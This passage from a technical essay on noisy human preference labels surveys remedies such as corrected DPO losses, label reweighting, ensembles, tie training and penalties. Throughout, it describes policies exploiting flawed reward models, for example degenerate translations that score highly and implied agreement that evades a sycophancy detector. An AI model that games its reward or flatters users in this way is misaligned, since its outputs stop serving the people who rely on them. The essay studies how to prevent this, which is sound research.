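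The table shows how three scores changed on the English–German task when the researchers optimised different metrics. COMET is another metric trained on human judgements, while BARTScore uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text.

| Metric optimised | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | −435% | −100% |
| COMET | +2% | +13% | −15% |
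| BARTScore | −80% | −574% | −100% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. The smaller fall in BLEU under COMET does not necessarily mean worse translations, since BLEU also penalises good paraphrases. The model trained against BARTScore also collapsed, often writing "Mallorca!" over and over on the German–English task.

Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel review to the training data. The translator's parallel training texts contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suggest that related texts in BLEURT's training data led the metric to score such sentences leniently. The subject of the review supports this explanation, but they did not remove the hotel reviews and repeat the experiment.

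Missing data could plausibly explain BLEURT's high scores too. Competing translation systems rarely translate a news sentence as a hotel review, so human ratings would contain few examples of fluent text unrelated to its source. BARTScore does not learn from human ratings and failed in a similar way, so such a collapse does not require errors in the ratings. Yan and colleagues instead attribute BARTScore's collapse to its use of probabilities, which favours text that is easy to generate.

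### Crowd ratings and expert ratings

The translation ratings that train these metrics contain systematic errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* had professional translators, who could see the full documents, mark the errors in output from the 2020 WMT competition. It then compared the resulting rankings with those from the competition's own ratings, which came from crowdworkers for Chinese–English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English–German.

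The experts' and crowdworkers' rankings had a low correlation for English–German and a negative one for Chinese–English. Much of the disagreement in Chinese–English comes from one human translation, which the experts ranked above every machine translation and the crowdworkers ranked last. For the eight machine translation systems alone, the two groups agreed on which was better in 18 of 28 pairs, somewhat more than the 14 expected by chance.

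Linguists produced a second human translation by paraphrasing an existing German translation as heavily as they could. Professional translators ranked it above all the machine translations, but the competition's less expert raters placed it last of ten. *Experts, Errors, and Context* interprets this as support for the assumption that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easy to rate.

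If so, this is systematic label noise that favours literal translations. The evidence is limited because it rests largely on one unusual translation, and not all of the people who rated it for the competition were crowdworkers. When crowdworkers rated the same set of translations on a simpler scale, the unusual one came fifth of ten.

The rating method may also have affected the Chinese–English results. Crowdworkers saw a human reference instead of the Chinese source, so they could have marked down a correct translation for differing from the reference. That would also be a systematic error, but a developer could reduce it by hiring raters who can read the source.

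These errors may have become more important as translation improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that the studies used to justify crowd ratings tested older systems, and that their findings may not apply to better ones. A preference for literal wording affects the choice between two translations more when both are fluent than when one is full of obvious mistakes.

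Some automatic metrics agreed with the experts better than the competition's human ratings did. Even a metric trained on crowd ratings could do this, because the raters' independent mistakes average out. But if most raters preferred literal translations, the metric might still give them higher scores.

Pang and colleagues describe the WMT ratings that trained BLEURT as expert annotations, whereas *Experts, Errors, and Context* says that WMT relied on researchers and crowdworkers. BLEURT may therefore have learned to prefer literal translations, although this would not explain the repetition or the hotel review. Researchers could test for this preference by training one reward model on the WMT ratings and another on the experts' annotations of the same translations, then comparing how literally the resulting policies translate.

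## Tests of remedies

Every remedy for label noise depends on an assumption about which labels are wrong. The simplest remedies are designed for errors that are equally likely on every label, while the most specific require the developer to name the feature that annotators favour. Researchers often test remedies by flipping labels at random, because this is easy to do. For example, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) evaluates a method for reweighting preference pairs on summaries and dialogue with 20, 30 and 40% of the labels flipped at random. Success on such a test is weak evidence that a remedy will work when annotators favour longer texts, because those errors are not random.

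### Correcting the loss for random flips

If flips strike every label with a known probability ε, developers can adjust the loss to cancel their average effect. Let ℓ(w, l) be the Bradley–Terry loss for a label that names w as the winner and l as the loser. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a corrected version of DPO, usually called rDPO, on the loss

[(1 − ε) ℓ(w, l) − ε ℓ(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The second term subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have produced. If the clean label prefers A to B, the recorded label agrees with probability 1 − ε and names B with probability ε. Averaged over the two cases, ℓ(A, B) has the coefficient

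[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1,

and ℓ(B, A) has the coefficient

[−ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε) = 0.

Averaged over the random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. With unlimited labels, the correction turns a recorded share of wins s into (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. For example, an output that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 74% when 20% of the labels are flipped, and the formula restores the 90%.

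The same formula multiplies every share's distance from one half by 1 / (1 − 2ε), so it never moves a share across one half. In the earlier example of annotators who pick the longer text on 20% of labels, a shorter text that should have won 60% of its comparisons won only 48%. The correction lowers this to 47.5% with ε = 0.1 and to 46.7% with ε = 0.2, so the reward model prefers the worse text more strongly. The longer of two equally good texts won 60% of the labels. The correction with ε = 0.1 raises this to 62.5%, which increases the bonus for length from 0.41 to 0.51 points.

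With limited data, the corrected loss has another weakness. The gradient of the ordinary loss approaches zero once the model fits a label well, so the scores almost stop changing. The gradient of the corrected loss never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 for ε = 0.2. If a pair has only one label, training therefore keeps widening its margin, even if the label is wrong, until regularisation stops it or training ends.

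Restoring the wider margins may not always be desirable either. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' accuracy held up until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped, much as in Wu's experiments. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels also lowered the calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels was probably overconfident, and the flips reduced that overconfidence. Restoring the margins could bring it back.

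A simpler alternative is label smoothing, which adds ε ℓ(l, w) where the corrected loss subtracts it. Smoothing shrinks the margins further. With ε = 0.2, it lowers the 74% share to 64%, further from the clean share of 90%. In the example, it also reduces the length bonus from 0.41 to 0.24 points, but it weakens the reward for quality as well.

*Provably Robust DPO* reports that the corrected loss led to significantly higher win rates than ordinary DPO or label smoothing. The result held with a 7-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4 as the judge. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained the same ranking when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They compared each policy's responses with those of a DPO model trained on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. With 20% of labels flipped,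 ordinary DPO won 41.7% of comparisons, the corrected loss 46.6% and label smoothing 36.6%.

The correction recovered only about half of the performance lost to label noise, even though Luo and colleagues supplied the true flip rate. Limited data probably explains the rest. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces the signal to 60% of its original strength, and information scales with the square of that strength, so the 19,852 noisy labels carry roughly as much information as 7,100 clean ones. The corrected loss function matches the clean-label loss on average, but it can't restore the missing information.

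Luo and colleagues also simulated preference pairs in which they knew the true weight of every feature. In one simulation, labels were flipped mostly in pairs with a high value of an irrelevant feature. The corrected loss reduced the error in the size of the learned weights, but the angle between the learned and true weights stayed at 34 degrees, the same as with ordinary DPO. Because the direction of the weights determines which output scores higher, the correction made the reward stronger without making it better at ranking outputs.

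### Discounting individual labels

If only a few labels are wrong, they may stand out because the reward model contradicts them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each pair i its own offset δᵢ:

P(label i) = σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) + δᵢ).

The offset lets the model explain a label without changing the scores. To keep most offsets at zero, they add a cost c · |δᵢ| to the loss. For a pair with margin m, the best offset has a closed form:

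δᵢ = max(ln(1/c − 1) − m, 0).

With c = 0.5, a pair gets an offset only when the model scores the labelled loser higher, and the offset exactly cancels the negative margin. No label can then produce a gradient larger than 0.5. For the mistaken label on a clear pair described earlier, the offset cuts the gradient from 0.88 to 0.5, which is still about four times the gradient of a correct label.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the true one if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Their error bound contains a term proportional to the share of wrong labels, so if annotators mislabel 20% of pairs regardless of the dataset's size, collecting more data does not shrink that term.

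For their text experiments, they added the offset to DPO, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preference data, and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its outputs with those of the starting model. Compared with ordinary DPO, adding the offset raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. With 800 test prompts, any of these figures could be off by about three points by chance. The method gave an offset to 10.8% of the summary pairs but only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs. The dialogue data came from HH-RLHF, for which the lowest estimate of the error rate is 10%, so the method probably gave no offset to most of the mislabeled dialogue pairs.

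Bukharin and colleagues tested the offset on simulated robots by flipping the labels of the clearest pairs in each training batch. With about a quarter of all labels flipped, a running robot trained with the ordinary loss achieved 9% of the return it could reach with the true reward, and the offset raised this only to 21%. Errors on clear pairs should be the easiest to detect, but there were enough of them to distort the model used to detect them.

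Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, can go further and reverse a label. It gives each pair a reliability v between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the recorded label to

v · p + (1 − v)(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability that the labelled winner is better. A reliability of 1 leaves the label as it is, 0.5 makes it uninformative, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps v at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO, a competing method, uses each pair's margin to estimate whether the label is correct, reversed or a tie, and then mixes the losses for the three cases.

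The table shows how the methods performed when Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random. The last column gives pairwise accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over the three flip rates.

| Method | Win rate, 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Clean-test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.2% |
| Corrected loss | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.6% |
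| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 63.0% |

Even on test labels with no planted errors, accuracy ranks the methods almost in reverse order of win rate. A developer who chose by accuracy would have picked label smoothing, which produced the worst text.

Much of the advantage of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO may come from something other than finding wrong labels. PLC-DPO was no better than chance at directing its corrections to flipped pairs, yet its win rate matched RW-DPO's. Both methods also helped when no labels had been flipped. After one pass through the original data, they won about 49% of comparisons with the two-pass DPO model, while ordinary DPO won 38%. Discounting contradicted labels lets margins grow faster, so the advantage may come from moving the policy further from its starting point in the same amount of training. Comparing the policies at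 equal KL divergence would help separate the two explanations. The judge was itself a reward model, so its scores could also be biased toward particular styles.

RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the correct ones, so its corrections were somewhat concentrated on wrong labels. At a 10% flip rate, though, only a quarter of its flags were right.

Luo and colleagues prove that one label per pair sets a limit on what any such method can detect. Even someone who knew the true reward, and considered a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability

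1 / (1 + e^|d|),

where d is the true reward margin. The error is 27% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3. To identify every flip in a dataset of n pairs, all the margins would have to be around ln n. For 19,852 pairs that is about 10, a margin at which 99.995% of careful annotators would agree.

These methods can also make a systematic error worse, because they rely on a model that has already learned from the annotators' mistakes. If the longer of two equally good texts wins 60% of the labels, the model will contradict the labels that favour the shorter text. Ignoring a quarter of those labels would raise the longer text's share to 67% and its bonus from 0.41 to 0.69 points. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires an initial fit that points in the right direction, which errors tied to a feature can prevent. In their simulation of such errors, RW-DPO reduced the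 angle between the learned and true weights only from 34 to 32 degrees. No method recovered the true direction when 40% of the labels were flipped.

Some methods try to predict label errors from properties of the pair. FA-DPO does this with a logistic regression, and according to Luo and colleagues it gives the right answer only if that regression correctly describes the errors. Preference labels alone often can't establish whether it does, because real preferences and annotator errors can produce the same labels. For example, if the longer of two otherwise equal texts wins 60% of the labels, people may really prefer length by 0.41 points, or they may be indifferent and hurried annotators may have reversed a fifth of the labels that should have favoured the shorter text.

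SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, compares each label with those of similar texts. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. It matches labelled texts to the reward model's predictions, and the difference is larger when the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. The method has to match only a chosen share of the data, so it can leave out labels that disagree with those of similar texts. The best share was roughly one minus the noise rate, and a developer would have to estimate that rate.

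They planted errors in three datasets and trained small networks to predict the clean labels.

| Method | Squared error, HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss corrected for estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best competing method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Pan and colleagues also trained policies with the resulting reward models. On three safety tests, SelectiveRM raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter policy from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268, and from 0.658 to 0.684. These gains are evidence that handling label errors better can improve the generated text. However, the small networks took their input from an existing reward model, which already contained much information about human preferences. Starting from an ordinary language model might be harder.

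SelectiveRM would probably not detect errors made by annotators who favour length. A long text's neighbours may well be other long texts with the same labelling error, so the wrong label would match the labels around it.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tests a more drastic remedy, reversing suspicious labels before the final training. It sorts pairs by preference strength, which measures how far reward models score the text labelled as better above the other, and reverses the labels of the weakest 20%. The new reward model learned better from the altered data. But if the reward models used for scoring are all biased toward longer texts, the method will reverse correct labels that favour shorter ones.

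### Filtering and regularisation

Filtering discards doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to calculate a confidence level for the winner of each pair, and kept only pairs above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points between the gold scores, they discarded more than half of the pairs. When the label errors depended on how close the two outputs were, training on the remaining pairs still produced better summaries and dialogue than training on the full dataset.

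The filter did not help against uniform random flips. Gao and colleagues found that the error rate among the remaining pairs was the same at every threshold. The filter must therefore have considered only the size of the gap, because comparing the recorded label with the gold scores would have exposed every flip. Very strict thresholds, such as 0.99, made the results worse by leaving too little data.

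How well this filter would reduce a preference for length depends on when annotators use length as a shortcut. If they pick the longer text only when two outputs are nearly equal, removing close pairs removes most of the errors. If they do it on a random 20% of all pairs, then after filtering, the shorter text will still lose in 20% of the pairs where it is clearly better.

A developer also has no gold reward model, and a model trained on biased labels may misjudge which pairs are close in quality. If it rewards length, it may give very different scores to two equally good texts because one is much longer. Bukharin and colleagues tested a realistic filter, in which a first DPO model chose the pairs for training a second. The filter raised the win rate from 57.7% to 62.6% for summaries but lowered it from 59.9% to 55.1% for dialogue. Li, Kethireddy and Das likewise found that a filter tested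 on simulated robot tasks often failed when labeling errors fell on pairs with nearly equal scores.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, but it did not protect the policy from noisy labels. In summarization with random or Bradley–Terry label errors, it sometimes lowered the win rate. A likely reason is that the penalty limits improvements as well as spurious changes.

In the example with 20% hurried labels, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the longer text's share of outputs from 98% to 73%. It also reduces the share of a text that 70% of annotators prefer, from over 99.9% to 89%. A stronger penalty can therefore make a spurious feature less common in outputs, but it also removes some of the improvement that the correct labels support.

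Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, gave inconsistent results. Higher dropout rates made Gao and colleagues' policies significantly worse. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, adding dropout to DPO raised the win rate by 2 points for dialogue but lowered it by about 4 points for summaries.

### Ensembles and weight averaging

Two reward models trained on the same data can make different mistakes because their random starting weights or the order of their training pairs differ. An ensemble combines the scores of several such models so that one model's mistake isn't enough to give an output a high reward. Coste and colleagues compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

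In the noisy best-of-N tests described earlier, averaging did not prevent overoptimisation, but both of the more cautious methods did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. They matched or outperformed a single reward model at every KL penalty tested.

A simple example shows which errors each rule can remove. The numbers are the bonuses that five reward models give to a useless phrase.

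| Source of the bonus | Bonuses from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accident in one model | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Wrong labels that all five learned | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.795 |

Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models leaves their shared, systematic bonus for length unchanged. Penalising differences between the scores hardly helps either, because the models' estimates of the bonus barely differ. As the number of labels grows, these estimates approach the same value, and the ensemble becomes no better than one of its members.

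The success of the cautious methods with noisy labels does not contradict this. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and their five models probably learned the accidental patterns from these errors to different degrees. Taking the lowest score limits the reward for a pattern to what the model that learned it least would give. If the errors consistently favoured one feature, the models would disagree much less, and taking the lowest score would help less.

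Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead uses one network with three separate final layers that each produce a score. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, policies trained with this network scored about as well on a larger gold model as policies trained with three separate reward models. The shared network was trained for one pass through the data, and each separate model for three. However, the final layers all rely on the same network, so they share any spurious features it has learned.

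Weight averaging is another option that takes little compute to run. Developers fine-tune several reward models from the same starting point and average their parameters into a single model. If the scores change roughly in proportion to small changes in the parameters, the merged model's scores are close to the average of the separate models' scores. Like averaging the scores, weight averaging should then cancel errors specific to individual models but keep the errors they share.

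Training each model on a different part of the data would make the models less likely to share random errors. But each model would have fewer labels and would make more mistakes of its own. Splitting the data also wouldn't help with a habit common to all the annotators, because every part would contain it.

### Ties and neutral pairs

A developer who knows which feature the annotators favour can add training data that teaches the reward model to ignore it. In tie training, the added data consists of ties, which are pairs of equally good outputs that differ only in the spurious feature. The developer labels each pair at random, so each version wins half the time. Tie training discards no data, unlike the balancing of long and short winners described earlier.

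The logistic regression used earlier gives an idea of how many ties this takes. In that example, careful annotators choose the better text 90% of the time, and 20% of labels simply go to the longer text. Adding ties that differ only in length has these effects:

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.25 |
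| 3 | 1.52 | 0.11 |

Adding one tie per ordinary pair removes two-thirds of the reward for length and about a tenth of the reward for quality. Each further tie helps less, because a tie changes the model only to the extent that the model still scores one of the two tied versions higher than the other.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues use this fact to choose ties. They show that the push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m / 2), where m is the current model's margin for the pair. A tie with a margin of 2 pushes about 15 times as hard as one with a margin of 0.1. Their simpler selection rule ranks candidate ties by the size of this margin and trains on the largest. Another rule, which takes more compute, also estimates how the rest of the model will respond.

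Researchers tested the rules by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter language model on two tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and which hotel was better depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with better hotels in the training data and with worse hotels in the test data. In the other task, the safer of two responses was always better, and it usually contained more emojis than the other response in the training data and fewer in the test data.

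Accuracy was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis with 500 ties chosen by margin, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 chosen at random. Choosing by margin also did as well as the more resource-intensive rule on hotels and better on emojis. Moya and colleagues planted correlations and left the preference labels correct, so the experiment does not directly test the remedy on annotator errors. The mechanism should still apply to them, because a tie reduces the weight on a feature regardless of how the feature gained it.

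Constructing the ties is harder outside such controlled tasks. Moya and colleagues' method requires a transformation that changes the spurious feature but preserves quality. Deleting emojis is easy, but shortening a summary can remove information that a reader needs. If the shorter version is worse, labelling the pair at random adds a new error and teaches the reward model to give less weight to the missing information.

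RRM, a method by Liu and colleagues (2025), also adds neutral pairs to the training data. Moya and colleagues point out that it keeps many of the added pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute. Neither selection nor filtering helps with a feature if no pairs in the pool vary it. For example, a developer who created ties only for length would leave a reward for jargon or vague language largely intact.

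### Penalties and annotators' reasons

A developer who can detect the feature may also subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops policy training from making agreement with a user's false belief more common. For a given prompt, it is

max(0, λ · ln(m₁ / m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r / λ) among the starting model's agreeing and correcting outputs. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the policy that the unpenalised reward would have produced.

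For the stock phrase with a uniform bonus of 0.8 points, the formula gives a penalty of 0.8, and the phrase stays in 5% of outputs. When scores vary, the required penalty can be very different from the average reward gap. In the earlier example where one long summary in a hundred outscored all the short ones, long summaries need no penalty at λ = 1 but need one of 1.08 points at λ = 0.2, although they still score lower on average. A developer who weakens the KL penalty would therefore have to recalculate the correction.

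The method requires identifying which prompts contain a false belief and which outputs endorse it. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes that the policy can exploit, for instance by implying agreement without stating it. They propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief because calculating one for each prompt would take too much computation. They did not train a policy with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

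The penalty also only keeps the feature at its starting level, so if the starting model agrees with 30% of false beliefs, the trained policy will too. Length would be harder to handle this way than agreement, because agreeing with a false belief is always a mistake, while some posts need longer summaries than others.

Annotators could instead show which feature matters by giving a reason for each choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. If an annotator always sees a large red box beside a small blue one, a preference for the large box doesn't show whether size or colour matters. Their method converts the stated reason into a vector and splits each robot recording's representation into a part aligned with that vector and a remainder. It trains the aligned part to explain the preference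 and discourages the remainder from doing so.

The method improved the reward model's accuracy by up to 1.5 times when the test conditions changed and, in the best case, roughly doubled robots' performance on new tasks. For text, it would depend on annotators knowing and reporting their real reasons. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, annotators readily explained choices they had not made. A hurried annotator who picked a summary because it was longer might likewise write that it was "clearer".

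### New labels on the policy's outputs

Developers can also collect fresh human labels on the trained policy's outputs. This helps most when the original data did not cover the policy's new outputs. For example, annotators who saw Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries beside normal ones would have provided the low ratings missing from the reward model's training data.

Fresh labels can correct accidental errors too. In the earlier example, a rare phrase appeared in five training pairs, and random label flips favoured it in all five. Once the policy begins to use the phrase, developers can collect 100 new pairs in which only one output contains it. If the phrase always makes the text worse and annotators mislabel 20% of the new pairs, outputs with the phrase will win about 25 of the 105 pairs. These counts support a reward penalty of about 1.2 points for the phrase.

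The new pairs need to contain outputs that differ in the feature. Detecting that annotators choose outputs with a phrase 55% of the time, rather than 50%, takes about 400 pairs in which only one output has the phrase. Once 99% of outputs contain it, developers would have to label about 20,000 random pairs of new outputs to get 400 such pairs, or fewer than 450 if they paired each new output with one from the starting model. Labelling earlier in training, before the phrase became so common, would also reduce the number of labels needed. Developers may have to repeat the work after each round of training, since the next policy can exploit a different weakness.

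Developers could also spend the money on several labels for each pair. If annotators make independent errors on 20% of labels, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8% of the time. Majority voting eases the limit that Luo and colleagues proved for single labels, but the same budget then covers fewer distinct pairs. It also strengthens any preference the annotators share, as with the earlier majority votes on equally good texts.

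New labels do not remove a preference that annotators share, either. If annotators still pick the longer text regardless of quality on 20% of labels, each round of training will make the summaries longer. The summaries stop growing only when extra length makes them so much worse that careful annotators would choose the shorter version more than 62.5% of the time. The policy therefore ends up writing summaries that are too long, even though the reward model has plenty of labels for them.

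Ziegler and colleagues' project suggests that this can happen. Their annotators often judged the policy's newest summaries, but the new labels did not correct whatever part of the preference for copying came from annotators' shortcuts. Stiennon and colleagues introduced closer supervision of annotators, which addresses the labels themselves and can be combined with any of the methods above. To measure its effect on spurious features, researchers could give the same policy outputs to hurried and careful annotators, train a reward model on each set of labels, train a policy with each reward model, and compare the length and style of the two policies' outputs.
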